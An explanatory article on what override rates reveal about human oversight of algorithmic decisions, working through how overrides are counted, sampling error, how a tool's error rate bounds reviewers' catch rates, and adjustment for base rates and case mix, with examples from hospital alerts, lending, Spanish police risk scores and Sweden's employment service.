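# What Override Rates Show About Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decisions

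## What an override is and how the rate is counted

In human oversight of algorithmic decisions, a computer system recommends what to do about a case, and a person who is free to disagree makes the decision. The system may be a machine-learning model, a statistical score or a simple fixed rule. Hospitals, public agencies and banks work this way.

A doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and the hospital's ordering software warns that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can cancel the order, lower the dose or go ahead. In a system that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016, a child welfare hotline worker sees a risk score that software has calculated from government records, then decides whether the call needs an investigation. A loan officer sees that an applicant's credit score is a few points below the minimum, but approves the loan because the applicant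 has just moved to a better-paid job.

Organisations that work like this often report how frequently their staff depart from the recommendation. Many people take a low rate to mean that staff are rubber-stamping whatever the computer proposes. Others complain that a high rate means the tool is bad or the staff undisciplined. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes police officers in Durham, England, who used a tool called HART to assess whether suspects would reoffend. The officers frequently followed its recommendation, which the EDPS calls a classic case of over-reliance, but they would also frequently follow a tool that was usually right. Complaints about high rates are common in medicine. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviews 23 studies, in which clinicians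 overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts.

The amended Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and must remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

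Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is already in force, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that wants to keep such decisions outside the article needs a person to be genuinely involved in them. The Dutch regulator's consultation draft, AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), repeats the test from European guidelines that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The UK rewrote its rule in 2025 around the phrase "meaningful human involvement", and the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets an override rate, so anyone who cites a rate as proof that oversight is real or a sham has to explain why the rate supports that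 conclusion.

### Terms

The *tool* is the algorithm, score or alert system that makes a recommendation about a case. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the recommendation and has authority to decide otherwise. An *override* is a decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a reviewer could have overridden.

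The words "could have" matter in that definition. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers were formally allowed to change the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Where changes were prohibited, advisers could not override the algorithm, so a rate of zero there is not evidence about their judgement.

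An override rate lumps good overrides together with bad ones. Separating them takes three more quantities:

- The *error rate of the tool*, or e, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong by a stated standard.
- The *catch rate*, or c, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override.
- The *false-override rate*, or f, is the share of right recommendations that reviewers override.

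An *appropriate override* is one that independent experts, using written criteria, judge to have been justified. Expert judgement is the best standard available for many overrides, but experts can disagree. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department, then judged 382 alerts from patients' records. Their agreement, measured by κ, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded properly. They settled their differences by discussion.

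*Case mix* means the proportions of easy and hard cases, and of different kinds of case, among those under review. The *base rate* is the share of a tool's cases that have the condition or outcome it is meant to identify. The *cut-off* is the score at which the recommendation changes from one option to the other, and the *positive predictive value* is the share of a tool's alerts or flags that are correct. Lenders call it a *low-side override* when an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* when an officer declines one who scored above it. *Missing outcomes* are results that nobody can observe because the decision prevented them, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

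*Automation bias* means following a recommendation even though available information shows it is wrong. Evidence for it has to come from cases where the recommendation was wrong. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy declined significantly when the suggestions were incorrect. The Durham example includes no comparable test.

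*Alert fatigue* is reduced attention to alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms that might produce it: overload, when clinicians have too much information to sort through, and desensitisation, when they see the same alert repeatedly. Researchers mention alert fatigue far more often than they measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alert research. Ten reported override rates, three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and one offered a working measure of alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose instead measuring a sustained fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, but this approach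 still needs testing.

### Choosing what to count

Two organisations can follow the definition of an override rate and still get different figures from the same events. McCoy, Russo and Wright (2023), in *Clickbusters letter response*, give an example from earlier work, in which analysts computed the rate in three ways for one month of medication alerts at each of two institutions.

| What counts as an override | Institution A | Institution B |
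|---|---|---|
| Every override response | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| The initial response only | 62.3% | 77.9% |
| An override whose order nobody discontinued within 24 hours | 50.7% | 62.8% |

Changing the definition moves each institution's rate by about 16 percentage points, which is more than the 12-point gap between the institutions when both count every response. If A published its initial-response figure and B its 24-hour figure, their rates would look almost the same (62.3% and 62.8%), although B's rate is 12 to 16 points higher whenever both use the same definition.

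Repetition is part of the trouble, because software may show the same warning each time somebody reopens or renews an order. McCoy and colleagues found that the frequency of alerts differed by more than 60% between counts of all alerts and counts of unique ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) covers 101,492 allergy alerts from a single year, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. Those alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11 each. If a warning appears five times for one patient, and the doctor dismisses it four times and then changes the prescription, the override rate is 80% when counted by alert but zero when counted by the patient's final outcome.

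Researchers count repeated alerts in different ways. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, a study of an emergency department, merges successive alerts into a single order when they involve the same doctor, patient and drug. The planned trial in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025), where an alert prompts doctors to prescribe the overdose antidote naloxone, will report acceptance both per alert and per patient. Reporting both is safer, because a large gap between them shows that a few persistent alerts dominate the total.

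A reviewer's first response may also differ from the final decision, so following a case for longer can raise or lower the override rate. At the two institutions the rate fell, because some clinicians overrode a warning and then stopped the order within a day. In Seoul it rose. Park and colleagues drew 200 alerts that the computer log classed as overridden and 182 that it classed as not overridden. They then read the patients' records and counted an override whenever a doctor had issued the identical prescription again within 48 hours. They found that 355 of the 382 alerts were overrides, so in at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances, doctors had withdrawn the order when the warning appeared and then entered it again. The resulting rate, 92.9%, does not describe the whole department, since Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode. In other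 settings too, a log of first clicks can be a very poor record of what reviewers went on to do.

Some decisions follow a recommendation only in part. A doctor warned about a dose may lower it by less than the software advises, and a loan officer may approve a smaller loan when the score pointed to refusal. Counting these cases requires a written rule on whether they are overrides. The available data may also determine how a change is counted. In the emergency department study on merged alerts, the records captured a new dose of the same drug but could not link an alert to a switch to another drug, so the researchers counted the new drug as a separate order.

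The counting rule also has to cover cases where the reviewer doesn't respond. The alerts in Seoul were passive: they appeared as text beside the order and required no response, so the record was the same whether a doctor read the text and rejected it or never noticed it. Ray and colleagues allow "override" to cover non-response, a limited response and outright dismissal. That definition is reasonable for collecting studies but poor for finding out whether anyone was exercising judgement. If a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, non-response is counted as acceptance instead, which lowers the override rate even though nobody has agreed to anything.

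The override rate also depends on who counts as the reviewer. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital admission alert that appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. When that clinician dismisses it, the log records an override by someone who had no decision to make. The emergency department study excluded as-needed prescriptions because the nurses who gave the final confirmation did not receive the alerts. In offices where a worker proposes a decision and a supervisor signs off, the supervisor may reverse the worker's override. The organisation then counts one override or none, depending on whose decision it records.

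Lastly, many cases never reach a person. Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applications, lets software decide the 8,000 clearest and sends the other 2,000 to loan officers, who override 200. The override rate is 10% of the cases officers reviewed, or 2% of all applications, and a press release could honestly report either figure. The 10% figure fits the definition, because no officer could have overridden the other 8,000, but it describes how officers handled borderline cases and should not be used to describe the lender's decisions as a whole. Recommendations can also fail to appear, so the naloxone trial will track the share of patients flagged by its model for whom at least one alert appeared.

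What to count depends on the question. Counting every alert shows how much interruption clinicians put up with. To find out whether reviewers change what happens to people, it is better to count the final decision in each case and record deferrals and non-responses separately. Either way, a published rate should have its numerator and denominator defined in words, because readers otherwise can't compare it with rates from elsewhere or with the same organisation's rate before a software update.

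### Overrides without disagreement

Even under a careful definition, a logged override may not mean that the reviewer thought the tool was wrong. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert for primary care doctors whose patients had chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. When the doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert proposed starting or increasing a blood pressure drug, with boxes for the drug and a blood test already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

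The alert fired 1,243 times and doctors overrode it 742 times, or 59.7% (the paper gives 59.6%). The most common reason, given in 283 cases, was that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement. In 188 cases the doctor planned to review the chart, and in 179 to discuss the matter with the patient. These three reasons account for 88% of the overrides, and a doctor who gave any of them could still have prescribed the drug later. Another 11 responses were "will order different dose", which is closer to agreement than to refusal.

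Samal and colleagues conclude that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation and had clinically appropriate reasons to wait. That may be too generous, because a doctor who only wants to dismiss a box that blocks the screen will also pick a plausible reason from the list. One free-text comment demanded, in capitals, an end to an alert that prevented the visit from starting. Other comments showed disagreement ("Does not have CKD") or agreement ("already discussed"), and some doctors pointed out that a specialist was managing the patient. The 59.7% includes all of these responses.

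The override rate also depends on how deferrals are counted. Doctors chose "remind me next visit" 182 times, and Samal and colleagues counted these responses separately. Counting them as overrides would raise the rate to 74.3%, while excluding them from the calculation would make it 69.9%.

Recorded acceptances are no more reliable than recorded overrides. In the study by Samal and colleagues, clicking "accept" only placed the orders in a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors placed the blood test order in 28.2% of firings and signed about a third of those orders, so roughly 9% of firings led to a signed blood test order. For the most common type of drug, they signed 33% of the orders they had placed to start treatment and 12% of those to increase it. The study also found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient wrote in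 to ask about a medicine on the list that the patient had never taken, and a log would count that order as accepted advice.

The study was part of a randomised trial in which the alert ran silently in the background for the comparison group, so those doctors never saw it. Doctors placed prescriptions and other orders in line with the recommendations in 49.9% of cases with the visible alert and 34.6% without it, and blood pressure fell by significantly more in the patients whose doctors saw it. So the alert changed what doctors did even though they overrode it most of the time, largely through orders they placed elsewhere in the software. The override rate could not have shown this because it covers only what happened inside the alert window.

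Recording the reasons for overrides helps, as long as the list separates "the recommendation is wrong" from "not now" and "not my patient". In the allergy alert data, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Clinicians who choose it accept the alert as valid but proceed anyway. Hospitals word their lists differently, and Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) address this problem for a US government health agency in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. An October 2026 review of hospital computing, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warns against assuming that an override means fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

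### Sampling error

A complete count of last month's overrides has no sampling error as a description of last month. Usually, though, the figure has to stand for how reviewers behave in general, and then chance matters. If reviewers override k of n recommendations, the estimated rate is r = k/n, and an approximate 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

For the blood pressure alert, with r = 0.597 and n = 1,243, the margin is 2.7 percentage points, or a range of about 57% to 62%. That is small compared with the 10 to 15 points that depend on how deferrals are counted. In large logs, the choice of definition generally affects the rate more than chance does.

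The formula can fail for small samples. Three overrides in 50 decisions make a rate of 6%, but the formula gives a lower limit below zero. An exact binomial interval, which statistical software computes directly, runs from about 1% to 17%. An auditor with 50 files therefore cannot tell a reviewer who almost never disagrees from one who disagrees in about one case in six.

Zero overrides is the figure most likely to cause alarm, but the margin-of-error formula fails there because it gives a margin of zero. If the true override rate is r and decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no overrides in n decisions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible when no overrides are seen. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, r ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule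 of three". Zero overrides in 300 decisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, but zero in 30 is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%, so a spot check of 30 files that finds no overrides is weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

This margin of error assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same reviewer are not. One reviewer may override far more often than another, so an additional decision by the same person adds less information than the first decision by someone new. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per reviewer and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's decisions are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical decisions. With ten reviewers making 100 decisions each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 decisions provide about as much information as 92 independent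 ones. At an override rate of about 10%, this increases the margin of error from 1.9 percentage points to about 6.

The rule of three has the same problem. Zero overrides in 1,000 independent decisions would put the true rate below 0.3%. But if each of the ten reviewers had a fixed habit, the sample would amount to ten observations, and about a quarter of the wider staff could still have a habit of overriding. Repeated alerts about one patient are dependent in the same way, so the 101,492 allergy alerts carry much less information than that many independent alerts would. The usual remedy is to draw reviewers or patients at random many times, keeping each one's decisions together, and to use the spread of the recomputed rates as the margin of error. This is unreliable with only a handful of reviewers, so it is better to print each reviewer's number of overrides beside their number of decisions.

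## What the tool's error rate implies for the override rate

If a tool is wrong in 4% of cases, reviewers have good reason to override it about four times in every 100. An override rate of 0.5% therefore looks too low and 20% too high, and rates this far from the error rate do reveal something about the reviewers. A rate of 3% looks about right, but a rate close to the error rate is compatible with both excellent and useless reviewing.

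### The identity

Every override is of either a wrong recommendation or a right one. Wrong recommendations make up a share e of the total and reviewers override a share c of them, which adds e × c to the override rate. Right recommendations make up the remaining 1 − e, and reviewers override a share f of those, which adds (1 − e) × f. The override rate r is the sum:

r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Suppose the tool is wrong in 4% of cases, and reviewers override half of its wrong recommendations and 1% of its right ones. Then the override rate is 2% + 0.96%, or just under 3%. These reviewers are 50 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, yet about a third of their overrides are mistaken, because the tool makes 24 right recommendations for each wrong one.

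An organisation that knows the override rate r and the tool's error rate e still has two unknowns, the catch rate c and the false-override rate f, and only one equation. Rearranging it gives f = (r − e·c)/(1 − e), so each possible catch rate implies a different false-override rate. If r = 3% and e = 4%, reviewers could be catching none of the tool's errors and overriding 3.1% of its correct recommendations, catching 75% of the errors and overriding no correct recommendations, or anything in between.

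### Two reviewers with the same rate

Suppose a tool with a 4% error rate makes 10,000 recommendations, so 400 are wrong and 9,600 are right. Reviewer A overrides 300 recommendations (3%), all of them wrong. Reviewer B also overrides 3%, but chooses them at random. On average, B overrides 12 of the 400 wrong recommendations and 288 of the 9,600 right ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
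| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors caught | 300 | 12 |
| New errors created | 0 | 288 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 100 | 676 |

With no reviewer there would have been 400 errors. A removes three quarters of them, while B adds 276.

The share of final decisions that are wrong is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, which simplifies to e + r − 2·e·c. It is lower than e only if e·c is more than half of r. In other words, reviewing reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. (This counts all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't.)

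Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, give a smaller example in which a tool makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person overrides three. The final decisions are 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% accurate, depending on which three the person overrides. They also prove that people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will not, on average, improve on a tool that is right more than half the time. Reviewer B is an example. When c and f both equal r, the final error rate is e + r(1 − 2e), which increases with r if e is below one half.

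The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" can hide the difference between A and B because they are used in two ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and B often does both. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the terms to totals, so people are over-reliant if they override the tool less often than it errs. By that definition, A and B are equally over-reliant. Auditors who describe staff as over-reliant should state whether anyone looked at individual cases.

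The parts of the identity can move separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models checked work for flaws, with and without a detailed trace of the steps behind it. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, adding the trace cut the share of flaws that the models missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of sound items that they rejected from 39% to 60%. If a rejection counts as an override, the override rate rose from 69% to 80%, and less than one of those 11 points came from catching more flaws. The share of wrong final verdicts rose from 20% to 30%, though someone watching only the override rate might have concluded that the models had become more vigilant.

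### What the two figures establish together

Although r and e cannot separate A from B, they do rule some things out. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so e·c cannot exceed r. Dividing by e gives

c ≤ r/e.

When the override rate is below the tool's error rate, we can calculate the minimum share of errors that got through without reviewing individual cases. If reviewers override 0.5% of recommendations and the tool is wrong in 4%, there are 50 overrides and 400 errors in 10,000 decisions. Even if every override was right, 350 errors, or 87.5% of the tool's mistakes, got through.

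When r is above e, the limit is on the other side. Right overrides cannot outnumber the tool's errors, so at least r − e of all decisions are mistaken overrides. As a share of overrides, that is

mistaken share ≥ 1 − e/r.

With an override rate of 20% and the same 4% error rate, reviewers overrode the tool 2,000 times, but it made only 400 errors. At least 1,600 overrides, or 80%, replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

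Each limit describes the best case. The reviewers who overrode 0.5% may have caught no errors at all, and if the reviewers who overrode 20% chose at random, 96% of their overrides were mistaken rather than 80%. Each limit also covers only one kind of failing. Reviewers with a low override rate may have been wrong in the few overrides they made, and reviewers with a high rate may have caught every error the tool made. When r equals e, neither formula rules anything out, so a match between the two rates does not show that oversight is healthy.

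*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a tool that sometimes errs is not reviewing. Over a long run, an override rate of zero does mean that the operator caught none of the tool's errors, but over a short run there may have been none to catch. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, there is a 61% chance that 50 recommendations in a row will contain no error. An operator may also read every file carefully and independently reach the same wrong answer as the tool. That person is reviewing, though not well enough to be useful, and needs training more than a reminder to pay attention.

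One more measurement is enough to solve the equation. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, advises combining correction rates with qualitative reviews of cases, since a high rate is not necessarily desirable. If such a review finds that a share d of the overrides were right, then

c = d·r/e and f = (1 − d)·r/(1 − e).

For r = 3%, e = 4% and d = 60%, the catch rate is 45% and the false-override rate is 1.25%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends another method, which is to plant known faults among the cases, along with fault-free controls, and count how many faults reviewers find. This measures the catch rate directly, although the planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's own.

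### Three assumptions

The limits assume a choice between two options, where overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. With more options, a doctor can reject a dose that is too high and prescribe one that is too low. The identity still holds, because it depends only on departures from the recommendation, but some overrides counted as catching an error still end in a wrong decision. When several options are acceptable, overriding a right recommendation may do no harm, in which case 1 − e/r overstates the damage.

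There must also be an agreed standard of error. If the tool predicts who will repay a loan, and loan officers also consider whether the repayments would leave the borrower in hardship, an override can be wrong when judged on repayment alone but correct when hardship is also considered.

Finally, r and e must describe the same cases. Consider again the lender whose officers see only the 2,000 borderline applications and override 200 of them. Suppose the score is wrong in 4% of all applications but in 15% of the borderline ones, where errors are likely to be more common. Comparing the officers' 10% override rate with the 15% shows that they caught at most two thirds of the errors in the applications they saw. Comparing it with the 4% would lead to the unsupported conclusion that at least 60% of their overrides were mistaken.

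### Where an estimate of e comes from

The tool's error rate is easiest to estimate from validation data, meaning past cases with known answers on which the developer tested the tool. An organisation often has this estimate before it reviews any cases. But the error rate may be different on current cases, partly because it changes with the base rate, and the recorded answers may be wrong. The published figure may also measure the accuracy of the tool's predictions, whereas reviewers see recommendations, which also depend on a cut-off.

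A better but more expensive source is a random sample of current recommendations judged by independent experts. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, because those contain the errors the reviewer missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and having reviewers form an independent judgement before they see the recommendation. The experts should likewise judge each case without seeing the tool's answer or the reviewer's.

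Such samples are usually too small for an organisation to learn whether its staff override too little or too much. If experts judge 200 recommendations and find eight wrong, the estimate of e is 4%, with an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. Suppose the override rate is 3%. If e is 8%, reviewers catch at most 38% of errors. If e is 2%, at least a third of their overrides are mistaken.

Experts make mistakes of their own, and the identity applies to them as well. Say they recognise 90% of wrong recommendations and wrongly condemn 3% of right ones. With a true error rate of 4%, they will report 0.9 × 4% + 0.03 × 96%, or about 6.5%. Reviewers who caught every error and made no false overrides would have an override rate of 4%, and would appear to have missed at least 38% of the errors. If the experts' own rates are known, perhaps from a second panel, the correction is

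e = (reported rate − 3%)/(90% − 3%).

The experts in the Seoul study agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant, so a different panel could have produced a considerably different error rate.

Later outcomes are easy to misuse as a source for the error rate, even though they look like the most objective one. Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officials put police acceptance of the scores at about 95%. About 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" one reported further harm. It would be a misuse of these figures to compare r = 5% with e = 8% or 14% and conclude that officers catch at most 63% or 36% of the errors.

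That calculation would be unsound. A low score estimates probability, so whether one woman was later harmed does not by itself show whether her score was right. Police protection may have prevented some attacks, and some women will not have reported theirs. The acceptance figure covers scores at every level, whereas the harm figures cover only the lowest two. The acceptance figure may also be much older than the harm figures, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same 95% to a 2014 study.

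The Star also cites a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with the system, 55 of whom (56%) had a negligible or low score. This is serious evidence about the system, but 56% is the share of killings that followed a low score, while the error rate, e, is the share of recommendations that were wrong. Because killings are a tiny fraction of cases, the two can differ greatly.

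For refused loans and other cases with missing outcomes, this source gives no estimate at all.

### Using the override rate as the error rate

Measuring e takes effort, but using the acceptance rate in its place means assuming that reviewers are perfect before assessing them. An organisation that reports a tool as 97% accurate because reviewers accepted 97% of its recommendations has assumed that every override and every acceptance was right, that is, c = 100% and f = 0.

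If an organization compares the override rate with an "error rate" calculated from the overrides, the reviewers will pass whatever they did. Both formulas become uninformative, since r/e is 1 and 1 − e/r is 0. Reviewer A's and Reviewer B's overrides would each imply an error rate of 3%, when the true figure is 4%, and B would appear to have caught every mistake. If staff approved everything, the tool would appear flawless. A manager could then cite the tool's accuracy to explain the low override rate, even though the accuracy figure comes from that rate.

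The same thing can happen less visibly when an organisation stores the final decision as the outcome of the case, as many do. If a developer later tests the tool against those records, each wrong recommendation that a reviewer accepted counts as correct, and each right one that a reviewer overrode counts as an error. The error rate measured in this validation is therefore the override rate, r. An assessor who wants an independent figure has to find out how the "correct answers" in the test data were decided, and whether the people who supplied them had already seen the tool's recommendation.

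A high override rate does not by itself show that the alerts are bad, so judging them requires separate evidence. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio looked for such evidence at a hospital where clinicians overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts. In 70% of alerts the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Presuming that these patients tolerated the drug, they conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

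An error rate of 70% would mean that at least 29% of the overrides were mistaken, and a rate of 52% would mean at least 47% were. Neither inference is safe. The true share of wrong alerts could be well above 70%, because an alert may still be wrong when the patient has no record of the drug, and only 9.7% of all alerts involved the exact drug listed as the allergen. The evidence is also partly circular, because many patients had received the drug after the allergy was recorded as a result of a clinician overriding an earlier alert, and the study does not establish from their charts that no reaction followed.

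Masud and colleagues offer another explanation, that clinicians override most interruptive alerts automatically. This fits their finding that clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the patient had not. If previous use is a reasonable sign of a false alert, c and f were almost identical, much as for Reviewer B. But the two rates would also be nearly identical if almost all the alerts in both groups were false, and we can't tell which is true from an override log.

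### A deployment with both figures

Organisations seldom publish both an override rate and an error rate for the same tool. One exception is the Swedish Public Employment Service, which in 2020 introduced a tool that estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. The tool recommends that the jobseeker either search independently or join a support programme. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) examined 130,705 decisions from 2022 and found that the 892 caseworkers who made them deviated from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average. The service put the tool's accuracy at 68%, against 57% for random classification, so the error rate, e, is about 32%.

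Since r is below e, the first limit applies, so caseworkers caught at most 13.5/32, or 42%, of the tool's wrong recommendations. At least 58% went through. Between 18.5% and 45.5% of final decisions were wrong, depending on which recommendations the caseworkers changed, so these two rates are not enough to determine whether the caseworkers helped. The finding that some errors passed would hold even if the 68% accuracy figure were fairly far off, because caseworkers could have caught every error only if e were 13.5% or lower. If e were 20%, they could have caught at most 68% of the errors.

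The count of errors is less reliable. When the service checked case files by hand, 20% to 25% mentioned a job or course missing from its registers. These gaps would make some correct predictions that a jobseeker would find work look like errors, and some wrong predictions that a jobseeker would stay unemployed look correct, so the true e could be higher or lower than 32%.

The 68% also applies to the tool's predictions, not its recommendations. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the letters that explain these decisions, reports that the service adjusts its cut-offs to meet volume goals linked to its budget. If the tool had always been followed, 91% of jobseekers would have searched independently, and Rambjer estimates that 56.6% of them would have found full-time work within six months. If a recommendation to search independently is wrong whenever the person does not find such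 work, about 39% of all recommendations were wrong, before counting any errors among the other 9% of jobseekers. This higher error rate lowers the maximum catch rate from 42% to 34%.

Caseworkers may reasonably reject both standards. The service wants to help both the people at greatest risk of long unemployment and the people who will benefit from its programmes, and these are not always the same people. A caseworker who sends someone with fair prospects on a useful course has not necessarily made a bad decision, even though the prediction they overrode was correct.

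The override rate is also uncertain, because the data contained no single record of what the caseworker decided. Rambjer inferred most decisions from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If the tool recommended someone for intensive support and they found a job after six weeks, their case may count as an override. If there are many such cases, the real override rate is below 13.5%, and the maximum catch rate is lower too.

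The caseworkers were also not entirely free to disagree. In 2022 they needed a committee's approval to move a jobseeker into job search assistance, one of the programmes, against the tool's recommendation. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* cites interviews in which some caseworkers were reluctant to ask for exceptions because the group in charge rarely granted them. The 42% limit therefore applies to the tool, staff and rules together, and is not a fair measure of the caseworkers' judgement. It also applies only to the period before April 2023, when the service updated the tool because it performed poorly. Later override rates need a new estimate of e.

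## Adjusting for case mix, base rates and cut-offs

A tool's error rate depends on the cases it handles. If the mix of cases changes, or the organisation changes which cases get a recommendation, the override rate can double or halve even if reviewers still treat each kind of case the same way. Anyone comparing two offices, or one office in two different years, has to allow for this before drawing conclusions about the staff.

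### Base rates

A hypothetical alert for a disease fires for 90% of patients who have the disease (90% sensitivity) and does not fire for 90% of those who don't (90% specificity). A general clinic and a specialist clinic each use it on 10,000 patients. In the general clinic, 2% of patients have the disease, and in the specialist clinic, 20% do.

| | General clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
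| Patients with the disease | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 1,800 |
| False alerts | 980 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 69% |
| Override rate of a faultless reviewer | 84% | 31% |

With b for the base rate, the general formula is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)].

A reviewer who made no mistakes would override every false alert and no correct one, so the correct override rate would be about 84% at the general clinic and 31% at the specialist clinic. If specialists overrode 84% of their alerts, at least 64% of those overrides would be mistakes.

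The difference depends on counting only alerts. If the clinics also treat silence as a recommendation to do nothing, the tool makes 1,000 errors per 10,000 patients in both places, and a faultless reviewer overrides 10% of its recommendations in each. (The two match only because sensitivity and specificity are equal.)

A base rate of 2% is realistic for screening. Taiwanese studies cited in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026) found mouth lesions that were highly suspicious or needed referral in roughly 0.9% to 2.2% of people. Developers often test their tools on populations where the disease is much more common. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, report that about half the patients in studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have the disease, because a lower share would require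 a much larger sample. At a base rate of 50%, nine in ten of the example's alerts would be correct. A hospital that therefore expected its doctors to override 10% of alerts, but saw them override 84%, might blame the doctors for a difference caused entirely by the lower base rate among its patients.

The same effect appears in software that detects bleeding in the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a positive predictive value of 49.6% to 60.8% among unselected emergency patients, and higher values in groups where 35% to 37% have a bleed. Radiologists who dismiss 40% to 50% of these alerts in an ordinary emergency department may therefore be making no mistakes.

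Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between clinics. Specialists may see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and more patients with other conditions that trigger false alerts. Klontzas and colleagues recommend testing a tool on local patients, which gives a better estimate of the expected override rate than combining the developer's sensitivity and specificity with a local base rate.

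### Case mix

Suppose reviewers in each of two offices override 2% of recommendations in routine cases and 20% in complex ones. The North office handles 900 routine and 100 complex cases, so it records 18 + 20 = 38 overrides, a rate of 3.8%. The South office handles 500 of each and records 10 + 100 = 110, or 11%. South's rate is nearly three times North's, although both offices have the same override rate for each type of case.

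Direct standardisation estimates what each office's rate would be if both had the same mix of cases:

1. Calculate the override rate for each type of case in each office. Here it is 2% for routine and 20% for complex cases in both.
2. Choose a standard mix. The two offices together handled 1,400 routine and 600 complex cases, which is 70% and 30%.
3. Multiply each office's rates by the standard shares and add the results: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

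Both offices have a standardised override rate of 7.4%, so case mix accounts for the entire gap. The 7.4% can't be interpreted without knowing the standard mix, because a mix of half routine and half complex cases would have given 11% for both. Anyone who publishes a standardised rate should also publish the mix.

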